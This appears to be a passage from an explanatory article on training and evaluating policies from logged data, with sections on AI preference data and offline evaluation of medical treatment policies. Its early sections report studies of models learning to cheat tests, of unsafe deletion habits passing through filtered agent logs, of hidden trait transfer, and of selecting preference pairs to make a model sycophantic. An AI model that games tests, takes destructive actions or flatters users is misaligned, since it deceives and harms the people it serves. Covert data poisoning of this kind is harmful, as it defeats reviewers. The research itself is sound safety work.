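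Individual labels can also be wrong. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to examine Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people compared responses from an AI assistant. An influence function estimates how a model's error on a small trusted dataset would change if one training example counted slightly more. If the error would rise, the example may be mislabeled.

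To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. In a second version, they flipped 4.17% to favor flattering ones. Influence functions were better at finding the flipped labels than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection. Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original labels and asked people to review 100 that it had flagged. The reviewers judged 47 to be wrong. The method had picked out the most suspicious cases, so this figure is not the error rate of the whole dataset.

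### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

When a log comes with a success check, developers can discard the failures and train the student model to imitate the rest. As with Decision Transformer, the student then learns the behavior policy, reweighted by each response's chance of success. The filter removes responses that always fail and keeps the teacher's proportions among those that always pass. If the teacher wrote one kind of correct answer three times as often as another, the student will too.

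In a 2025 coding experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to treat the wrong one as a special case. The model cheated this way 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, removed the remaining cheats using another language model, and inspected the dataset by hand. They then deleted the system prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on these answers.

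After training, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind, even though every final answer in its training data was honest. A control model, also trained on honest answers but with the system prompt left in place, cheated less often than before training.

The filter had checked only the final code, but the training data also included the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. The system prompt had been removed, so the student learned to reason this way without being told to.

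An invented example shows how this could increase cheating. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 10% of problems, and cheats 20% of the time when it does and 2% of the time when it doesn't, for an overall rate of 3.8%. If training raises the 10% to 50% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 11%. The honest endings in the training data work to reduce cheating, so the result depends on which effect is larger. This would fit the results when the researchers trained other models on the same answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. All of them still cheated more after this training than after training with the system prompt in place.

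The researchers did not train a model on the code alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning contributed. In later experiments, some of them reduced cheating by reversing the procedure. They generated answers with an instruction not to cheat, then trained on those answers with an instruction that allowed cheating.

### Preferences hidden in number sequences

The reasoning in that experiment contained clues that a person could read. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the subliminal learning experiment with models that anyone can download.

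A teacher model, whose system prompt told it to love a certain animal, continued 30,000 sequences of random numbers. A filter removed anything that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, trained on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. A control student trained on sequences from a teacher that had no such prompt. Both students then answered questions such as what their favorite animal was.

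The effect appeared for most animals in Qwen2.5-7B and was stronger for politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals.

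A simple classifier could barely tell the panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control's. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how such data can still have an effect. For each sequence they define a preference gap:

gap = log P(sequence | trait prompt) − log P(sequence | neutral prompt)

Liu and colleagues average the second term over several neutral prompts. For sequences that the biased teacher wrote, the expected gap is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the trait prompt changes the teacher's output. If the average gap is 0.01, a typical sequence is about 1% more likely under the trait prompt, which is too small a difference to identify the teacher. But over 10,000 independent sequences the gaps add up to 100, so the whole dataset is e¹⁰⁰ times more likely under the trait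 prompt.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the gap of a single sequence correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on it would move the student toward the trait. Over 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's total movement rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Penalizing this movement during training, which requires knowing which trait to look for, reduced the share of malicious responses from students of a malicious Qwen teacher from 29.5% to 6.4%.

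A model can also pass capabilities to another model through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy and then answered general instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters than one trained on the original model's answers to the same 11,000 prompts.

### Unsafe habits in filtered agent logs

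Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent's unsafe behavior can pass to a model trained on its filtered outputs. They trained a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the correct action. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or generating reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, such as "delet", "wipe" or "purg". They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could destroy something or choose a milder action.

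There were two controls. One student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The student models also worked in a simulated environment where they could investigate before acting and where their tool calls took effect:

| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, simulation | Simulation runs that destroyed something |
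|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| student, random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| student, reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| student, deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Some of the increase in the first column is unrelated to the teacher's habit. Dang and colleagues explain that the short plans teach a student to commit to an action at once, and that action is sometimes destructive. This effect nearly disappeared in the simulation, but the deletion teacher's student still chose a destructive action first about 20 percentage points more often than either control. Results varied widely between training runs. The 35.5% is the average of three runs that gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. When a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always complied.

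Dang and colleagues had a language model check the remaining plans for any hint of destructive intent, but this stricter filter did not help. It removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate in the plan-only test was then 41.8%. The visible actions don't explain the transfer either. The deletion teacher's surviving plans used milder actions than the reversible-action teacher's, so imitating them should have made the student more cautious.

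The filter may also have carried information. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans, depending on the run, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. For some prompts it left no plans. Even if every surviving plan is harmless, the pattern of missing plans can reflect what the teacher tended to delete. This cannot be the full explanation, because the filter kept most of the data from larger teachers (14 and 32 billion parameters), and their students still chose destructive actions far more often than the original models did.

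### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA, an inexpensive method of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a weight matrix W₀ directly, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

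Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, traced this pattern to two training choices, the learning rate and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. With the best learning rate for each rank, the trait transferred at low ranks with 10,000 examples, while high ranks and full fine-tuning needed more. With 250,000 examples, the trait transferred at every LoRA rank Feng tested, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew toward a million. Repeating the original 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than two passes over 25,800 different ones.

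*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, in the small model Pythia-160M. LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, although it can greatly reduce the data required.

Nief and colleagues also found, independently of this dispute, that the trait may appear only when the system prompt matches the one used in training. In one test, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves named wolves 50.4% of the time with the default system prompt and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. An evaluation without the system prompt would have missed most of the change. Sampling answers can also miss a trait. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps before the word began to appear in the answers.

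### Different teachers and selected pairs

Cloud and colleagues argue that subliminal learning occurs because the teacher and student start from the same model. When a copy of the teacher's original model learns to match the teacher's numbers, its weights move in the same direction as the teacher's did, which also changes its answers to unrelated questions. A different model starts with different weights, so training on the same numbers should move its weights in a different direction.

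Liu and colleagues tested this with three model families. Each student trained on the quarter of the teacher's sequences with the highest preference gap, as measured by the student itself. The table shows how often the students named owls as their favorite animal:

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
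| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Before training, Qwen and Llama named owls about 1% of the time, so a teacher from another family had little or no effect on them.

However, traits can transfer weakly between different models. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students with different settings and counted those that favored the target animal more than any control did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students did so, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in the animal's probability. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% did so, with a median increase of 0.8 percentage points. Ordinary text may transfer traits more strongly than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment toward New York City or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through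 normal-looking text.

Using a different model as the teacher gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tested this way, even though the student wrote the training text and a filter removed all mentions of bears. The teacher's probabilities still covered animal words, and excluding those words from the loss sharply reduced the transfer in a related test with the same model as teacher and student.

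Preference data can carry a trait between models even if no biased model wrote any of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which is mainly about recovering a hidden instruction from data, describes how to select such pairs. For a system prompt *s* that describes the trait, each pair gets the score

w = [log p(y⁺|x, s) − log p(y⁻|x, s)] − [log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)]

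The score is high if the prompt *s* makes the scoring model favor the winning response more than it otherwise would. In one experiment, the researchers used a prompt for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to score 740,000 ordinary preference pairs. They kept 25,000 pairs and trained on them with DPO. The resulting model was more sycophantic than both the original model and one trained on a random selection. Such effects also transfer to students from other model families. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait and keep their original labels, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time has no reason to reject them.

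## Why the same log is a weak test of the new policy

Researchers found many of the problems above by running the learned policy in a simulator or on test prompts. A hospital can't do that with an unproven treatment policy, so it has to use off-policy evaluation, which means estimating from its records how patients would have fared under it. Analysts usually set aside some patients for testing, which helps against overfitting, but the same doctors treated those patients too. When the new policy would have chosen a different treatment for a patient, the records don't contain that treatment's outcome.

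### Four ways to estimate a policy's value

Importance sampling gives more weight to logged trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the behavior policy did. With π for the new policy and β for the behavior policy, a trajectory's weight is

w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × …

with one factor for each decision. If G is a trajectory's return and the log contains n trajectories, the estimate is

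(1/n) × Σ w × G

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many such logs, but only if the analyst knows β, β has some chance of taking any action that π might take, and there are no unobserved confounders. Its variance can be enormous because a few trajectories may have very large weights.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

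Σ w × G / Σ w

The result is an average of logged returns, so it cannot fall outside their range. This lowers the variance but introduces a bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

For a model-based estimate, which uses no weights, the analyst trains a value function Q̂ for the new policy and averages its predictions for the actions that policy would take. Training in fitted Q evaluation, a common version, resembles Q-learning but uses the new policy's action instead of the highest-valued one. Such estimates vary little from log to log, but they can be badly biased because extrapolation error recurs wherever the new policy picks an unlogged action.

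A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct it. Working backward from the last step of each trajectory, the analyst computes

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ × (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

and averages the results for the first step. V̂ is the model's prediction averaged over the new policy's actions, and wₜ is the factor for that one decision.

Suppose doctors choose at random between two drugs, giving drug B to 20% of patients, and 75% of patients survive on B. The new policy gives everyone B, and the model wrongly predicts 90% survival. Each B patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The table shows the estimated survival for two possible logs of 100 patients:

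| Estimator | 20 received B, 15 survived | 28 received B, 22 survived |
|---|---|---|
| importance sampling | 75% | 110% |
| weighted importance sampling | 75% | 79% |
| model-based | 90% | 90% |
| doubly robust | 75% | 74% |

In the second log, 28 patients happened to receive B. Importance sampling still counts each of them five times, so it estimates a survival rate above 100%.

The doubly robust estimate is correct on average if either the model or the behavior probabilities are right, but it can be wrong if both are wrong. An analyst who thought doctors gave B to 25% of patients would use a weight of 4 and get 78% from the first log.

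### How few patients count

If the new policy is deterministic, a trajectory has a nonzero weight only if every logged action matches the action the policy would take. Suppose the policy agrees with clinicians half the time, independently at each of 20 steps. The chance of a complete match is then 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The sepsis dataset described earlier has 19,275 patients, so the expected number of complete matches is about 0.02.

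In about 98 out of 100 logs of that size, no patient matches and importance sampling gives an estimate of 0. In nearly all the others, one patient matches and has a weight of about a million. If that patient survived, the estimated survival rate is about 5,400%. These estimates average out to the correct value, but none is close to it. With 90% agreement at each step, about 2,300 patients would match.

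Effective sample size measures this loss of data:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted trajectories that would give an equally precise estimate. For 100 trajectories with equal weights, it is 100. If one trajectory has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it is 3.9.

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care. Their log covered 2,531 admissions, but the effective sample size was 3.33. They estimated the return of three policies by two methods:

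| Policy | Fitted Q evaluation | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| learned policy | 0.390 | −0.475 |
| clinicians | −0.051 | 0.283 |
| random doses | 0.137 | −0.111 |

The two methods give different answers on whether the learned policy is better than the clinicians. The 95% interval for the learned policy's weighted estimate runs from −3.197 to 1.222, so that estimate is nearly useless. Fitted Q evaluation gives a narrow interval, but the clinicians' row is a reason to distrust it. Reweighting the clinicians' decisions to match their own policy should change nothing, so their weighted estimate of 0.283 should be close to the return they achieved. Fitted Q evaluation estimates that return at −0.051, below the value for random doses.

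Both methods favored the learned policy on 274 admissions from a hospital in another country, but the effective sample size was 8. Lee and colleagues say further off-policy evaluation is needed.

### Early tests on the sepsis records

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues examined how far these methods could be trusted. They randomly split the sepsis patients 50 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and each time learned a policy and estimated its value. They scored survival as 100 and death as −100, so a policy's true value had to lie within that range.

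The unweighted estimators, including the doubly robust one, varied by many orders of magnitude more than that. Weighted versions gave plausible values, and adding a model reduced their spread. The purely model-based estimate varied least but was far too optimistic. With a discount of 0.95 per step and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would have a value of about 50. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was 70, which would require zero mortality and much shorter stays. The physicians' policy had a value of about 30, with 21% mortality.

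The ranking of policies depended on the estimator. The weighted doubly robust method favored the learned policy over physicians, random treatment and no treatment, but some of the model's overestimation carried over into its results. Estimates made without the model showed no such advantage and ranked never treating anyone best. The only patients who matched a no-treatment policy had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they had been less ill to begin with.

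On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate came mostly from unusually short stays. Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

Re-clustering the same measurements changed most of the recommended treatments, so each estimate also applies to only one of the many policies that can be learned from the log.

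A simpler test is to check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to agree with the policy. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and the actual dose, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But they got similar curves for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a small gap mostly meant that the patient had received little treatment. Such patients tend to be less sick and die less often.

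Researchers still report this kind of evidence. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* summarizes a 2025 study that used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin in septic shock. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, which appears to describe the same model, reports lower mortality among patients whose care matched its recommendations. The researchers trained the model on more than 3,500 patients and made the comparison in nearly 11,000 others. Testing on new patients guards against overfitting, but it doesn't explain why some patients' care matched. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026), which makes a similar comparison for herbal prescriptions, warns that matching care may simply be a sign that patients were better managed.

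### When random treatment outscores reinforcement learning

If random treatment scores higher than clinicians, the evaluation method is probably at fault. Luo and colleagues used this check on sepsis records. Under their early-warning reward, the clinicians' actual average return was −4.39. The estimates for some of the other policies were:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
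|---|---|---|
| random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| supervised learning | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| plain Q-learning with a neural network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random treatment scored higher than the clinicians, supervised learning, CQL and IQL. Plain Q-learning scored slightly higher than random treatment, but the best score, −3.78, came from another naive rule, whose agreement with the clinicians' treatments rounded to zero. Three quite different policies, one of which never gives either drug, all scored exactly −4.58, most likely because the same few patients supplied nearly all of the weight for each.

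The doubly robust estimates are even harder to believe. Every policy scored far above the clinicians, and the policy of giving every patient the maximum doses ranked second of ten. Luo and colleagues attribute this to errors in both the value model and the estimated behavior policy. The behavior model was least accurate where it predicted small probabilities, and dividing by a small probability produces a large weight. Recalibrating the model made the largest weights even larger.

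Reinforcement learning did better with the mortality reward, where it generally scored above the naive rules. Under the early-warning reward, CQL scored −1.90 among patients whose condition had improved quickly but unevenly, compared with −3.01 for supervised learning. But random treatment also scored higher than the clinicians in that group (−3.14 compared with −3.41).

### Policies that a log can evaluate

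More frequent rewards make better use of a log. A reward at step 3 depends only on the first three decisions, so per-decision importance sampling multiplies only those three factors. In the 20-step example, the logged treatment of about 2,400 of the 19,275 patients still matches the new policy at step 3. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) added rewards based on organ failure and used 9 treatments instead of the usual 25, so that the log would cover each one better. It also let the policy decide every hour, which increases the number of decisions that have to match. A precise estimate of organ-failure scores does not show whether more patients would survive.

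A policy that stays close to past practice is also easier to evaluate. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied whether to give a drug that removes excess fluid, a decision made once a day for up to eight days. They sorted patients' conditions into 60 states. In 36 of these, the choice made little difference to the estimated outcome, so they had the policy defer to the clinicians.

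With the deferral step, the effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 hospitalizations, whereas without it no candidate policy had an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation set. But a policy that defers can change little. This one disagreed with the majority of clinicians in only two states, and it was estimated to reduce mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of about 0 to 1.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues regard such an estimate as only a preliminary step toward prospective studies.

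A policy can also spread its choices over several treatments, so that more of the logged decisions count in its evaluation. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians and used a value function to choose among its proposals. They can calculate the exact probability of every treatment, which is needed to compute the weights. Their doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 above the clinicians' value (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), and the result from fitted Q evaluation was consistent with this. But both estimates come from the same database as the training data.

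For recommender systems, Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, builds this concern into the choice of policy. If rewards lie between 0 and M, the variance of the importance-sampling estimate is at most

M² × (average of w²) / n

so the method subtracts a multiple of the average squared weight from each policy's estimated value. Chapagain recommends publishing the effective sample size, the largest weight and the share of unsupported choices next to the estimate. Readers of the sedative study could judge its weighted estimate because the effective sample size stood beside it.

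### Designing a log for the test

An organization that is still collecting data can randomize some of its decisions and record the probabilities. Analysts then do not have to estimate the behavior policy, and no unrecorded factor can influence the randomized choices. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out which probabilities to use for a single decision with a yes-or-no reward, such as whether a user plays a recommended song.

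Let π(a) be the probability that the new policy shows item *a*, β(a) the probability during logging, and μ(a) the chance of success. If the log never includes an item, the estimate is too low by π(a) × μ(a). If it includes every item that the new policy might show, there is no bias, and the variance from one observation is

Σ π(a)² × μ(a) / β(a) − (true value)²

The variance of the importance-weighted estimate is smallest when the logging policy's probability β(a) of choosing item a is proportional to π(a) × √μ(a), where π(a) is the new policy's probability of choosing the item and μ(a) is its success rate. Items with a high success rate need extra data because only successes add their weight to the estimate.

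In an example from the paper, users play item A 90% of the time when they see it and item B 10% of the time. The new policy would show A to 90% of users. The formula gives these variances:

| Logging policy | Shows item A | Variance per observation |
|---|---|---|
| uniform | 50% | 0.79 |
| the new policy itself | 90% | 0.15 |
| best | 96% | 0.11 |

Uniform logging needs about seven times as much data as the best design, and even running the new policy directly is slightly less efficient than that design. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations from a logging policy that favored promising items gave about the same accuracy as 100,000 from uniform logging.

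That advantage depends on knowing roughly what the new policy will do. A log that concentrates on ten items provides little evidence about a policy that prefers others. If a company knows nothing about future policies or success rates, uniform randomization is the safest choice in the worst case. Douglas and colleagues also do not cover sequences of decisions, where the weights multiply. In a hospital, doctors could randomize only between treatments they consider equally acceptable for the patient.

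### Simulators, other hospitals and trials

Analysts can build a simulator from the records and run the new policy in it as often as they like. *EHR-MPC* (2026) tests sepsis policies in a simulator and by weighted importance sampling, and notes that the simulated results depend on how faithful the simulator is. The review *Medical world models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify bias.

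The log doesn't show what happens after a treatment that nobody gave, so a simulator built from it has to assume an outcome. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) shows how much that assumption matters in ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from sepsis records. By default, an unsupported treatment has the average effect of the supported ones in that state. Random treatment is then worth 0.780, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782. If an unsupported treatment ends the episode instead, random treatment is worth 0.008 and the clinicians' policy 0.416. The paper proposes reporting the range of values that fit the supported data, which shrinks to a single number for policies that never choose an unsupported treatment.

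Records from another hospital provide a somewhat more independent test. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) evaluates an offline RL policy for insulin doses. In internal testing on 920 patients, the policy's estimated reward was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for clinicians. On 649 patients from an external dataset, the gap was smaller, with −0.63 for the policy and −1.02 for clinicians. In separate comparisons, the policy was similar to or better than senior clinicians on safety and effectiveness. The external test can reveal whether the policy depends on one hospital's habits, but it still estimates the policy's reward from decisions that clinicians made.

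A randomized trial avoids the problem by observing what happens to patients under the new policy. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior physicians. Over five days, blood glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the physicians. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0), so the system met the trial's standard for being no worse than the physicians.

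The system draws on health records, but Ying and colleagues do not describe it as reinforcement learning, so the trial is an example of how to test reinforcement learning policies rather than evidence that they work. Doctors also reviewed each recommendation before using it, and they accepted 752 of 760.

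## Inferring the objective behind logged behavior

All of these estimates score a policy by the reward labels, which may not match the objective behind the logged behavior. In the warehouse log, the labels give higher reward for speed, but the controller's programmer wanted to keep the robot away from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover such objectives by searching for a reward function that would explain the recorded behavior.

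### A model of how the actor chooses

To get from behavior to reward, an analyst needs an assumption about how the two are connected. A common one is the softmax choice model:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (sum of exp(βQ(s, a′)) over all actions a′)

The number β measures how consistently the actor picks the better option. (Some earlier formulas used the same letter for the behavior policy.) If β = 0, the actor chooses at random, and if β is very large, the actor almost always takes the best action. For two actions, the model reduces to

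log(P(a₁|s) / P(a₂|s)) = β × (Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂))

Economists call the same model dynamic discrete choice. They attribute variation in behavior to influences on the actor that the analyst cannot see, whereas computer scientists usually assume that the actor randomizes. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) explains that both assumptions lead to the same equations and the same inferred rewards.

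### An algorithm that needs only a log

Kang and colleagues' algorithm, GLADIUS, needs states, actions and next states, but no reward column. It sets β to 1 and assumes that the analyst knows the reward for one "anchor" action in every state, such as 0 for doing nothing. It trains two neural networks. One estimates Q(s, a), and the other, ζ(s, a), predicts the value of the next state. Training repeats these steps:

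1. For each logged tuple, move ζ(s, a) toward V(s′), the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s′, a′)) over all actions.
2. Adjust Q so that the softmax model gives the logged actions a higher probability. This determines only the differences between actions in the same state.
3. Where the logged action is the anchor, also move Q(s, a) toward the known reward plus γζ(s, a). This sets the overall level of Q in that state.

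At the end, the algorithm computes the reward of every action as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a taxi driver works for two hours. In the first hour, the driver either stays downtown (the anchor, with a reward of 0) or takes a passenger to the airport, with equal probability. In the second hour, the driver either waits (also with a reward of 0) or looks for passengers. The probability of looking for passengers is 80% downtown and 50% at the airport.

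Looking for passengers downtown is therefore worth log 4 = 1.39, and being downtown is worth log(1 + 4) = 1.61. At the airport, both actions are worth 0, so being there is worth log 2 = 0.69. Staying downtown in the first hour has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.45. The driver goes to the airport just as often, so going there must also have a Q-value of 1.45. Its immediate reward, the fare, is 1.45 − 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.82, which makes up for the lower value of being at the airport.

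The standard test for such methods is a 1987 problem about when to replace a bus engine. GLADIUS matched or beat existing methods on it, including on a version with very many states.

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, alternates between two steps instead. The algorithm runs conservative Q-learning (CQL) with the current reward estimate, then fits the reward to Q(s, a) − γV(s′). In this version of CQL, the penalty that protects against unlogged actions is

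α × (log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, logged action))

This is α times the negative log-probability of the logged action under the softmax model with β = 1. The term therefore both provides pessimism and fits the behavior, and it pushes the inferred reward toward actions the actor took often. Park reports better results on simulated robots than behavior cloning and two other imitation methods.

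### Why many rewards fit the same log

If the analyst assumes only that the actor behaved optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains any log, because every policy is optimal under it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) note in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards fit, no matter how many demonstrations there are. The softmax model rules out the zero reward if the actor favored some actions, because a zero reward would make all actions equally likely. However, this relies on treating action frequencies as evidence about the reward, and the other ambiguities remain.

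Reward shaping is one source of ambiguity in the inferred reward. Adding a potential-based bonus changes neither the best action nor the softmax probabilities. In the taxi example, suppose waiting at the airport is worth 1 instead of 0, perhaps because of a good café. The inferred reward for driving there then falls from 0.82 to −0.08, and both reward functions fit the log perfectly.

The two reward functions no longer predict the same behavior when the environment changes. If a new service returned the driver downtown before the second hour at no cost, the original reward function would predict a 70% chance that the driver goes to the airport, and the other would predict 48%. A wrong assumption about the anchor does not matter if the analyst only wants to reproduce the logged behavior, but it can make predictions about new conditions wrong.

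Shaping also complicates comparisons between inferred rewards, since two reward functions with very different values can describe the same preferences. Existing distance measures remove the shaping before computing a correlation, which requires averaging over many transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 possible transitions if any cell can lead to any cell, but an agent that only moves to neighboring cells produces fewer than 400. They propose a measure designed for data with many missing transitions. In their experiments, it was better than earlier measures at recognizing when two inferred rewards came from the same agent.

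The last ambiguity is between the strength of a preference and the consistency of the actor. Suppose that an actor takes the first of two actions 80% of the time. Then

β × (difference in Q) = log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

Only the product appears in the data. A careless actor with a strong preference and a careful actor with a slight one leave the same log. They would react very differently, however, if someone paid them 1 point to take the other action:

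| β | Difference in Q | Takes the first action now | Takes it after the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (careless) | 13.9 | 80% | 78% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 (careful) | 0.139 | 80% | 0.02% |

More data of the same kind will not distinguish these actors. A log that spans a known change in incentives might distinguish them, if nothing else changed at the same time. Otherwise the analyst has to assume a value for β, and the inferred strength of every preference depends on that assumption. This matters when someone weighs the preference against another goal, because a difference of 13.9 would justify a loss of 5 points and a difference of 0.139 would not.

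Consistency may also vary within a log. If the day shift splits 80/20 between two options and a night-shift operator splits 60/40, the night-shift operator may care less about the choice or may be tired.

### Actions that nobody took

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a reward fits with a measure of how badly it fits:

shortfall = (best possible return under the reward) − (the actor's return under the reward)

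In one example, a person eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the cake has a shortfall of 0.01, while one that assigns 0 to the muffin and 1 to the cake has a shortfall of 1. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, but the first describes the person's taste much better.

This allows an analyst to test a proposed objective. If the warehouse controller had been optimizing the reward labels, its shortfall should be near 0. The outer aisle averages about 4.5 and the center aisle 8, so the shortfall is 3.5, and the analyst would conclude that the controller was optimizing something else. But if the analyst restores the 40 emergency-stop runs that the safety team deleted, the center aisle averages only 3.5 and the shortfall under the same labels is 0, so the deletion changes the conclusion.

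The best possible return also depends on actions that are missing from the log. In a proof by Lazzati and colleagues, the actor always takes the same first action. The other action might lead to the same state or to one where the proposed reward is 1 higher. The actor's shortfall from the best possible return is therefore either 0 or 1, and which it is could not be determined even from an infinite log of this actor's behavior. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest shortfall that fit the logged transitions.

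If the log comes only from an actor whose behavior never varies, requiring a highest shortfall of exactly 0 leaves very few rewards, only those under which each logged action already has the best immediate reward. An analyst could not establish, for example, that a student dislikes studying but does it to succeed in a later exam, because an unlogged action might have led to the same success with less effort. Allowing a small shortfall admits such explanations, but also more wrong ones.

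### Mistakes and mixed sources

When many actors make the same mistake, the softmax model can treat it as a preference. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), using a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. With all 20 demonstrators in the data, 19 walked past any given shortcut, so a method that relies on frequencies infers that shortcuts are unattractive.

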